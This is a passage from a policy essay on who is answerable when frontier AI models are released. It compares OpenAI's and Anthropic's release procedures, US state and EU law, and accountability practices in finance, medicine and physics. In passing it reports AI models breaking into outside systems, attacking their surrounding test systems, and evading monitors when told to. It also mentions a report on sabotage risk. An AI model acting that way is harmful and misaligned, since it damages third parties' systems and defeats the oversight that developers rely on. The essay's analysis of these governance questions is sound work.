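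Each participant can point to a different cause. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed, which suggests a fault in the set-up. It also believes that Claude should behave well when other protections fail, which suggests a fault in the model and in how people trained it. Both faults can be real, and neither excuses the people responsible for the other.

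In July, Anthropic wrote that it was following a "blameless postmortem culture" and approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Ryan and colleagues also want staff to be able to report incidents without fear of blame, because people who expect punishment tend to hide their mistakes. Taking full responsibility kept Anthropic from using its partner as an excuse. But this is what Thompson calls collective responsibility, and it has the weakness Thompson found in the September 11 report. Anthropic explains its choice between the two versions of Mythos 5 by writing that "we ultimately concluded" users would prefer the more usable one. A reader learns the reason for the decision but not whether the safety staff agreed with it or could have stopped it.

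Anthropic could have answered this without naming or punishing anyone, by stating which role made the choice and which roles it consulted. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agreement gives METR access to employees, who may share confidential information, so its investigators can ask the people who chose that version of Mythos 5 what they knew at the time.

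## Who decides that a model may be released?

Under OpenAI's written rules, the chief executive or someone they designate decides whether a model may be released. Under Anthropic's, the chief executive decides together with a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Neither company's rules depend on how many people worked on the model.

Both companies set out these rules in their safety frameworks, which deal with the gravest risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A chatbot that gives a distressed teenager bad advice can do serious harm far below that scale, and the framework doesn't specify who decides in such cases.

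### From test result to release at OpenAI

The current framework dates from April 2025. For a new frontier model, the route is as follows:

1. Staff run automated tests. Each has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a "High" or "Critical" level of one of the tracked capabilities.
2. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, reads it and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for deeper study, such as expert red teaming or laboratory trials.
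3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. This covers how severe harm could come about, which safeguards address each route, how well they work and how much risk remains.
4. The group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger protections.
5. The chief executive or designee makes the final decision, which includes accepting any remaining risk.

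A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair and can decide without the group. OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster". The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so one person may decide even the recommendation. Giving the chair the final decision at least avoids split votes in which a panel accepts each condition for release but rejects the release itself.

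OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision. Its Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, can review decisions and demand reports. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that the committee belongs to the nonprofit side of OpenAI and owes its duty solely to the mission. But the campaign writes that the committee only "supposedly" has an effective right of approval over releases.

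The campaign has a point, because a right to reverse a release decision is weaker than a right to approve it. A committee that can only reverse decisions must act to stop a release, while one whose approval is required can stop it by doing nothing.

OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to meet legal requirements. It sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the first, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and adds manipulation and loss of control as risks. Its chapter on who is responsible for managing risk makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the European Union's code of practice, but names no individuals. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI decides on releases.

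### From risk report to release at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, relies on Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all of its public models and the riskiest ones it uses internally, so a new model doesn't automatically get its own. If Anthropic releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis.

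Experts at Anthropic assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. They then share the decision, the report and the internal comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose the board's members. An evaluator's written objection should therefore reach the directors even if the people who drafted the report disagreed with it.

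The officer's other duties include interpreting the policy, overseeing resources for it, reviewing major contracts and receiving reports that colleagues have broken the rules. Reports about the officer's own conduct must go to at least one board member. Co-founder Jared Kaplan took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in 2024, according to AI Productivity. The 2026 policy does not name the officer, referring only to "a designated member of staff". The procedure also does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

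These two cannot decide alone if Anthropic judges that the AI industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and a major argument for going ahead is that its own models add little to what rivals are already doing. The board and the Trust must then both approve the report. The extra check makes sense because every developer can use the same argument at the same time. OpenAI has a similar exception, which lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, but its framework doesn't require the board's approval.

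Outside reviewers receive the report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, so they can criticise the decision but cannot delay it. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the Trust requests one, or if the report covers a model that could largely automate AI research and omits important information. The Trust gained the right to request reviews and approve the reviewers in a revision that Anthropic (2026) dates to April.

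The table compares the two companies' procedures.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests? | Staff, with no team specified; sometimes outside evaluators | Internal experts; outside parties where appropriate |
| Who writes the assessment? | Staff, with no team specified | Internal experts |
| Who reviews it? | Safety Advisory Group | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders |
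| Who recommends? | Safety Advisory Group | No separate body |
| Who decides? | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can overrule? | The board | Not stated for ordinary reports; the board and Trust must approve if comparison with rivals plays a major role |
| Is the decider a named person? | No, an office that can delegate | No, two offices |

Anthropic requires a second official to take part in the decision, which is a clear advantage. OpenAI's arrangement also has an advantage, because a standing group must give the chief executive a recommendation with reasons. In ordinary cases, neither company gives the final say to anyone outside its management.

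A framework can also give the same decision-makers more discretion. In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. The chief executive and the officer now weigh the remaining risk against the benefits of going ahead, and Anthropic must publish its reasoning.

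### OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026

OpenAI's rules on who decides stayed the same through the summer of 2026, but the organisation that supplies the evidence changed twice.

In July, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. It was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed its safety organisation under a research lead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

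In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models and worked on ways to reduce them. According to CTech's account of that report, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI divided the work among existing teams, with different teams taking on cybersecurity and biological risks.

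Chen told staff that safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly explained the breakup of the Preparedness team as a way to bring research, safety, security and model development closer together. Critics reply that a safety team is less independent inside the research organisation than outside it, and finds it harder to hold up or stop a launch.

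Chen and the critics are mostly talking about different stages of development. Early on, it helps to have safety staff working with the model team, because they can object to a risky training method while it is still easy to change. A tester who first sees the model a week before launch can do little except ask for a delay. Just before release, independence matters more, because somebody has to be willing to say that months of colleagues' work isn't ready. A company could have both by placing most safety researchers with the model teams and keeping a separate group for the final assessment.

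The Safety Advisory Group might be that separate group, but its independence depends on who sits on it. The framework does not reserve seats for particular posts or bar the head of research and safety from taking one.

The end of the Preparedness team is harder to assess. In the first version of the framework, from 2023, OpenAI gave that team the job of running evaluations and sending regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 version has the same kinds of report but replaces the team's name with "we", so OpenAI didn't have to change its rules on who writes the reports when the team disappeared a year later.

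Specialists in biology may well assess biological risk better than a general team did. The danger is that no team will take responsibility for some of the work. For example, a risk may belong to neither cybersecurity nor biology, or each team may assume another is compiling a Safeguards Report. The May 2026 framework still lists a Head of Preparedness among the officials who can propose changes to it, and CTech's report doesn't mention what became of that post.

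Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cites a Wired report of a "messy reorganization" of the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models, just as some of those models were found to have broken into outside systems. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been launch safety lead on GPT-4, also left that July.

### The delay of Astra

Within weeks of the merger, OpenAI slowed the release of its most important model on safety grounds. After its models broke into Hugging Face, it had already paused some training for two weeks. On August 6, it concluded from new tests that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in.

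| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced the finding and paused work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted that run |
| September 1 | Rated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

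The release came 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had not published a release date before August, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing the release of one of its models over cyber risks.

The public record doesn't show who made any of these decisions. OpenAI announced them in three 2026 posts: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra*. All three use "we" throughout, and none names an individual author or mentions the Safety Advisory Group, the board's committee or the chief executive. Readers can infer from the framework that Sam Altman or a designee approved the release after receiving the group's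 advice, but not which of them did or whether the group recommended it.

Two executives, chief scientist Jakob Pachocki and Glaese, briefed reporters on the slowdown in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Glaese said that "we have put in place requirements and expectations for safe development". The briefing makes them the people to ask about the policy, but it doesn't show that they made the decision.

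Under the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18 it was still promising the update, and some training and evaluation of Astra continued under the stricter controls.

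OpenAI has a reasonable defence, because in early August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and it could argue that the new controls were the missing standard. A stricter reader would reply that a company can't meet a requirement to halt by writing new rules and carrying on under them. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides such questions of interpretation. Under OpenAI's, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model falls under the framework, but the policy doesn't specify who decides what "halt" means. Presumably the chief executive does, since all final decisions rest with that role.

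The judgement that Astra was safe enough was a matter of degree. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to, and OpenAI found it harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

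These results are mostly good, though one is worrying, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them all. But somebody had to decide that 91.5%, together with filters and monitoring, was enough, and as with the imagined skin cancer program, the published figure doesn't show who did. The framework requires a target for how well each safeguard must work but doesn't set the targets.

OpenAI's rules for stopping a model during training spread the decision more widely. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, "those teams are expected to pause the activity". The pause depends on people in three teams, and OpenAI doesn't specify which of them should act first, although eWeek described it as an immediate halt. With so little time, it would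 be safer to make one person on each shift responsible for pausing the activity.

### Testing under time pressure

In April 2025, The Decoder covered reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, defended the shorter reviews. OpenAI published its current framework that month, and it said it had made the revision partly because it could now release better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. OpenAI therefore relies on automated tests for every covered model and saves slower studies for doubtful cases.

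Shorter testing can be as good as longer testing, because software can run in an afternoon tests that once took a team weeks. But some faults only turn up after skilled people have spent time working with a model. The framework sets no minimum testing period, and it makes the chief executive or designee responsible for providing the necessary resources. The person who decides on the release therefore also has the most influence over how long the testers get.

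The release of GPT-5.5 a year later shows how tight the schedule can be. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two early versions of the model from April 2 to 9, 2026, and OpenAI released it on April 23. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports SecureBio's findings that the later version was among the best models on expert-level biology questions, beating all the human experts' scores, and that it usually recognised dangerous requests and kept its answers general.

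SecureBio had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get round the model's safeguards. The versions it tested also differed slightly from the one OpenAI released, so it planned to repeat the tests after the release. It concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration".

OpenAI had other evidence, including tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found no broad increase in dangerous biological capability over an earlier model. It treated GPT-5.5 as High for biology and applied the matching safeguards. That may well have been the right decision. But SecureBio's tests lasted eight days and left an important question open, and OpenAI released the model two weeks later. The passage giving the biological risk rating uses the usual "we", so readers learn what the outside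 testers thought but not who considered the open question and decided not to wait.

Anthropic, by contrast, once allowed more time for testing. When it reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024, it found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It judged that the extra time had improved them, and lengthened the required interval from three months to six to avoid "rushed elicitation", meaning hurried attempts to find out what a model can do. Anthropic also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The written rule did some good here, because it gave staff a definite standard to check their work against.

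More time can't settle every case, however. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and determined that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which was a sensible response to the doubt. The decision still depended on somebody's judgement as well as on a test score, so it matters more whose judgement it was.

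At Anthropic, too, public statements about a release don't always come from the people who approve it. In June 2026, the company released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks. Dianne Penn, a head of product management, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". Under the policy, the officer's duties include approving such releases.

### Who answers if the assessment was wrong?

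These procedures make clear who decided to release a model. In the earlier hypothetical case of the nerve agent, nobody tested the model in Hungarian. At OpenAI, the evaluator's clean result would go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, which would recommend release, and the chief executive would agree. If people were then hurt, everyone would know that the decision was the chief executive's, but what the chief executive had to answer for would depend on the written record.

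A Safeguards Report should include "any notable limitations" of its information. If the report included the fact that nobody had tested other languages, then the group and the chief executive knowingly accepted the risk. Otherwise, the chief executive can say "nobody told me", and the fault lies mainly with whoever compiled the report. That person isn't identified in the framework, even by job title. Thompson would reply that a competent chief executive should expect gaps in testing and ask about them. That expectation is fair for something as ordinary as language, but less so for a technical flaw that only a specialist could spot.

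Anthropic's procedure would leave a better record. If a colleague had asked about Hungarian during the internal review, the comment would have gone to the chief executive, the officer and then the board. At least 200 employees also see the full report, and any of them could notice the omission. With that many readers, each may leave it to someone else to speak up, but Anthropic makes speaking up less risky by accepting anonymous reports of possible rule-breaking and promising to protect those who make them.

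Neither framework sets a consequence for being wrong. Both companies promise "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when somebody breaks the rules, but the evaluator, the group and the chief executive in the example broke none. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but this covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company that followed every step and still made a bad decision would pass.

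Anthropic requires each of its Risk Reports to discuss certain decisions to use new models inside the company since the last report, including how it made them and whether they still appear reasonable. Accountability also involves consequences, which are left to the board. It can replace a chief executive but is unlikely to do so over one missed test.

Assigning the release decision to specific offices therefore helps with the easiest part of the problem to solve. However many people build a model, one or two offices decide whether to release it, and nobody in those offices can claim that the decision was someone else's. Large teams still make accountability difficult at the earlier stage, when they produce hundreds of test results and judgements that the deciders can't check themselves. The frameworks are vaguest about this stage, and OpenAI's became vaguer in 2025, when it stopped naming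 the team that did the work.

It would help if OpenAI made two small changes: having a specific role sign each Capabilities and Safeguards Report, and publishing the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and whether the chief executive followed it. OpenAI already records the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. It also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it doesn't promise to disclose disagreements between the group and the chief executive, which is when outsiders would most want to know who decided.

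## Does the law make any person answerable, and how do other fields do it?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all adopted rules for frontier models, but none makes a named employee answerable for a release. The duties and fines fall on the company. From 2028, Illinois will require one individual's signature, but that person will work for an outside auditor. The EU comes closest to assigning accountability inside the company, with a code of practice that describes which executives should hold which duties.

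| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Enforcement since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office |
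| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Who has the duty | The company | The company | The company | The company, which divides it among offices |

### What the three states require

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, was the template for the other two. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report, and a system card can serve as one. The report summarises how the company assessed catastrophic risks, what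 it found and how far outside evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

The framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments when it decides to release a model, but it doesn't have to identify who decides. A company that writes "we review the evidence" may well comply. The transparency report must give the public a way to contact the company, which could be a web form. It must also list the languages the model supports, but it doesn't have to say which of them the company tested. In the earlier nerve agent hypothetical, Hungarian could be on that list even though nobody had checked the model's refusals in Hungarian.

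California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. A company's good faith depends on what its staff knew, and the statute has no rule on whose knowledge counts. In a team of hundreds, an evaluator may know that a sentence in the system card is wrong while the executive who approved it does not.

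California's duty to report incidents is narrow, because most of the incidents on its list involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe. Claude's intrusions into outside systems are not known to have hurt anyone, so California would probably require a report only if the model had deceived Anthropic to get around the company's controls. The EU code is broader and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

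New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to file a statement every two years naming a point of contact and two backups. But the contact is only "responsible for receiving inquiries" from government, and the state doesn't publish the name. If the developer is privately held, the statement must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Officials won't learn from the statement who approves the developer's models.

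The act also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. That is fair to a company whose model somebody else has altered, but a developer could also use it to avoid blame when many people contributed to the harm. The state's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it would not need a new statute to ask who approved a release.

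Illinois also requires an audit, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls unique among the three states. The disclosure and whistleblower rules start in January 2027 and the audits a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Senate passed, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

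According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, that report must include the lead auditor's signature certifying the results and an assessment of the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the requirements. The assessment may be more useful than the signature, because an auditor can hardly judge whether the right people have enough power without finding out who they are. However, the audit checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

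The three statutes refer to the "person" who trains a model, but a company is legally a person too. None of them lets victims sue for a violation, since only the attorney general can seek the main fines. The families in the nerve agent case would have to rely on ordinary injury law, which all three statutes leave in place.

### How the EU code divides responsibility

The AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and order corrections since August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

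Under Commitment 8 of that chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces, a company must define who is responsible for what "across all levels of the organisation". It divides the work into four parts:

- Oversight: a committee of the board, or another independent body, supervises how the company manages serious risks.
- Ownership: the executives who run research or products manage the risks their own work creates, and handle incidents. They pass narrower duties down to the managers under them.
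- Support and monitoring: at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, checks on this work and conducts risk assessments. This executive must not also run research or products.
- Assurance: a head of internal audit, or someone similar, tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

A company that follows this plan is presumed to have met the commitment, though it may choose another arrangement that suits its structure. It must also give the people with these duties enough staff, money, information and computing power. This requirement addresses the complaint of Jan Leike, who left OpenAI after the Superalignment team struggled to get computing power. But the code covers only resources for managing a model's risks, which may not include long-term research.

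OpenAI's current practice may not meet the rule on monitoring. Mia Glaese, who took over the company's safety teams in July 2026, is vice president of research and safety. If Glaese were also the monitoring executive, OpenAI could not rely on the standard plan. It could give the monitoring to somebody else or argue that its own arrangement works equally well.

Before release, a company that has signed the code must also send the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and how it decided to proceed, including whether independent evaluators influenced the decision. The public gets at most a summary of this report. For GPT-6 Astra, the regulator should learn much more from such a report than the public learned from OpenAI's posts.

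The code assigns duties to job roles, but the provisions on general-purpose models allow fines only against the company. The AI Office cannot penalize a chief risk officer as an individual for neglecting the job.

### Who can safely report a problem

Rules that make an office responsible for safety work only if bad news reaches that office, and someone who reports it may be risking a career. California therefore forbids developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who makes a report, meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague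 with power to investigate.

A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Its directors and officers see the reports every quarter, but officers don't see accusations against themselves. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to, say, a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This is a strong protection because companies usually know more than employees about why a dismissal happened.

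The definition of a covered employee leaves out many people who might see a fault. GPT-4's main safety lists name 65 of its 279 credited contributors, or about 23%. If a court treated those lists as the boundary, the other 214 would not be covered. An engineer outside the definition who noticed something alarming during pretraining could still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation, but would have less protection for reporting a danger that broke no rule. An earlier draft also protected contractors, including outside red teamers and labellers who work under contract. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators removed that protection and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

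Illinois uses the same definition of a covered employee, but the text that the Senate passed omits California's rule on the burden of proof. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final act has no whistleblower protection. The EU code treats it as a sign of a healthy culture when a company does not retaliate against "any person" who gives authorities information from their work about serious risks. This wording is broad enough to include contractors. The AI Office also runs a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

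California's new whistleblower protection doesn't cover telling a newspaper. David Robinson's essay about OpenAI in *The Atlantic* would not have qualified, even if he had still worked at the company and been a covered employee.

### The signature California dropped

An early version of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign an annual certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury. LegiPlex reproduces that version.

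Opponents of California's AI safety bill were mostly wrong to warn that developers could go to jail for mistakes about safety. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* discusses this claim, which the start-up investor Y Combinator promoted. Perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so an honest mistake doesn't count. But an executive might still worry about having to prove their honesty to a jury after a disaster.

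In August 2024 SB 1047's author removed the bill's perjury penalty and renamed the certificates "statements of compliance", according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The version legislators passed still required companies to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, according to Inside Global Tech's summary. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and SB 53 the following year had neither requirement.

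### How other fields name someone

Finance, medicine and physics have all had to decide who vouches for work that no one person could do or check alone.

| Field | Who vouches | For what | Main risk to that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| US listed companies | Chief executive and finance chief | The accounts and the controls behind them | Prison for a knowingly false certificate |
| UK banks | Each senior manager | A written area of responsibility | A fine or a ban |
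| Medical journals | The guarantor | The whole paper | Retraction and loss of reputation |
| Particle physics | Every author, after internal review | The collaboration's result | Loss of reputation or a leadership post |

### Sarbanes-Oxley certificates

In 2001 and 2002, accounting frauds brought down the American companies Enron and WorldCom. Their former chief executives later told juries that they hadn't known about the fraud. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 partly to make that defence harder. It works as follows:

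1. The chief executive and the finance chief are responsible for controls that bring important information to them.
2. They regularly evaluate whether those controls work, and report their conclusions.
3. They tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses, and about any fraud by people with a significant role in the controls.
4. Both sign a certificate with each quarterly and annual report. It states that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it is not materially false or misleading, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances.
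5. A separate criminal provision punishes an officer who knowingly signs a false certificate with up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if the act was wilful.

Step 4 alone would give officers a reason to stay uninformed, since an officer who knows nothing can sign truthfully. Steps 1 and 2 address this by making the officers vouch for how information reaches them. Many companies also ask lower managers to sign certificates for their own units, so that the two top officers can rely on them.

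In the first big criminal test, in 2005, an Alabama jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, of all charges over a $2.7 billion fraud, although five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Scrushy blamed subordinates. A civil court later ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion, which suggests that he was easier to hold liable in a civil case than to convict.

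Evidence on whether investors value certification by chief executives is mixed. In the summer of 2002, regulators ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that share prices barely reacted. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found that bank shares rose when their chief executives certified. Banks are unusually hard for outsiders to value, so investors may learn more from a signature. If so, the result is mildly encouraging for AI, where outsiders can check even less.

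There was also an adverse effect. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after the act companies did less to flatter their profits through accounting choices but more by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These changes leave the accounts accurate, so an officer can certify them honestly. The study can't isolate the effect of the signatures, because the act changed much else and followed a wave of scandals.

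### The Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped accountability by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, addresses the second excuse by requiring each bank to divide a list of required responsibilities among its senior managers and write a statement of what each one is responsible for. The bank also keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together, so a regulator can see gaps. Regulators approve each manager before they start.

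If the bank then breaks a rule, the regulator looks up which manager was responsible for that area. That manager is liable only if the regulator proves they failed to take the steps a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament had originally put the burden of proof on the manager, but the government dropped that rule before it took effect.

The case most like a model release is TSB's move to a new computer system in April 2018. The system wasn't ready, and many customers could not get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its supplier properly. He had too easily accepted the supplier's assurances that the system was ready. The case took five years, but it established who should have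 questioned the evidence of readiness, which is still unclear for many AI releases.

In 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the whistleblower who wrote an anonymous letter, but he kept his job.

Such cases are rare, which may mean managers have become more careful or that the standard is hard to enforce. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But firms have a reason to tell their regulator this, and the survey had no comparison group. Managers have complained about the paperwork, and in 2025 the British government proposed to reduce it.

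### Guarantors in medicine

ICMJE's rules make every author answerable for making sure that questions about a paper get resolved. Some medical editors thought this was too much to expect of large teams. In *When Authorship Fails* (1997), Rennie, Yank and Emanuel proposed listing what each contributor did and naming one or more guarantors, who make an extra effort to ensure the integrity of the whole. *The BMJ* adopted the idea. Its guarantor accepts full responsibility for the work, had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish. Neither a credit list nor New York's point of contact gives one person this combination of information, power and accountability.

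A guarantor who relies on someone else's data can still be wrong. In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, in about 96,000 patients with COVID-19. The data came from Surgisphere, a company run by one of the four authors. When critics raised doubts, Surgisphere refused to give independent reviewers the full data, and the other three authors retracted the paper within two weeks of publication. *The Lancet* then began requiring that more than one author directly access and verify the data.

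There is little evidence that guarantors prevent errors. Their practical value is that a journal knows whom to ask about a paper, and that person has agreed in advance to take questions.

### Review in physics collaborations

Papers from the big experiments at CERN, such as the one on the Higgs mass with its 5,154 authors, go through several internal checks. A small group first does the analysis, often without seeing the final result until it has fixed the method, so that people can't adjust the method until they like the answer. A committee of collaboration members from outside the group then reviews the work. Next, the whole collaboration can comment on the draft, and the analysts respond. After the leadership approves the paper, it goes out under the names of everyone on the author list, though members can withdraw theirs.

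These reviews sometimes fail. In September 2011, the OPERA collaboration reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Some members declined to sign the paper. A badly connected fibre-optic cable turned out to be part of the cause, and in 2012 the spokesperson and the physics coordinator resigned after colleagues held a vote of no confidence. In 2021, the LHCb collaboration reported signs that electrons and muons, their heavier relatives, behave differently in a way that contradicts standard theory. The following year it found that it had mistaken some other particles for electrons, and the effect disappeared.

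LHCb's own members found the error, which is a point in favor of a culture where people keep checking results after publication. OPERA's members could also show dissent by leaving their names off a paper, a signal that OpenAI's credited employees lacked. But physicists can take a year or more to review a result, and a wrong result rarely hurts anybody. An AI company with a release two weeks away could set up a similar committee more easily than it could spend that long on review.

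### A signed statement for a system card

Sarbanes-Oxley offers the closest fit for a system card, because it too concerns a public document that summarises the work of people the signers can't supervise directly. An AI version should not certify that the model is safe. Nobody could honestly sign that, because tests can miss faults. The signers could instead certify that:

1. they have read the card and the internal reports behind it;
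2. to their knowledge, the card is not materially false or misleading, including by omission;
3. the tested model is the one being released, or the card describes the differences;
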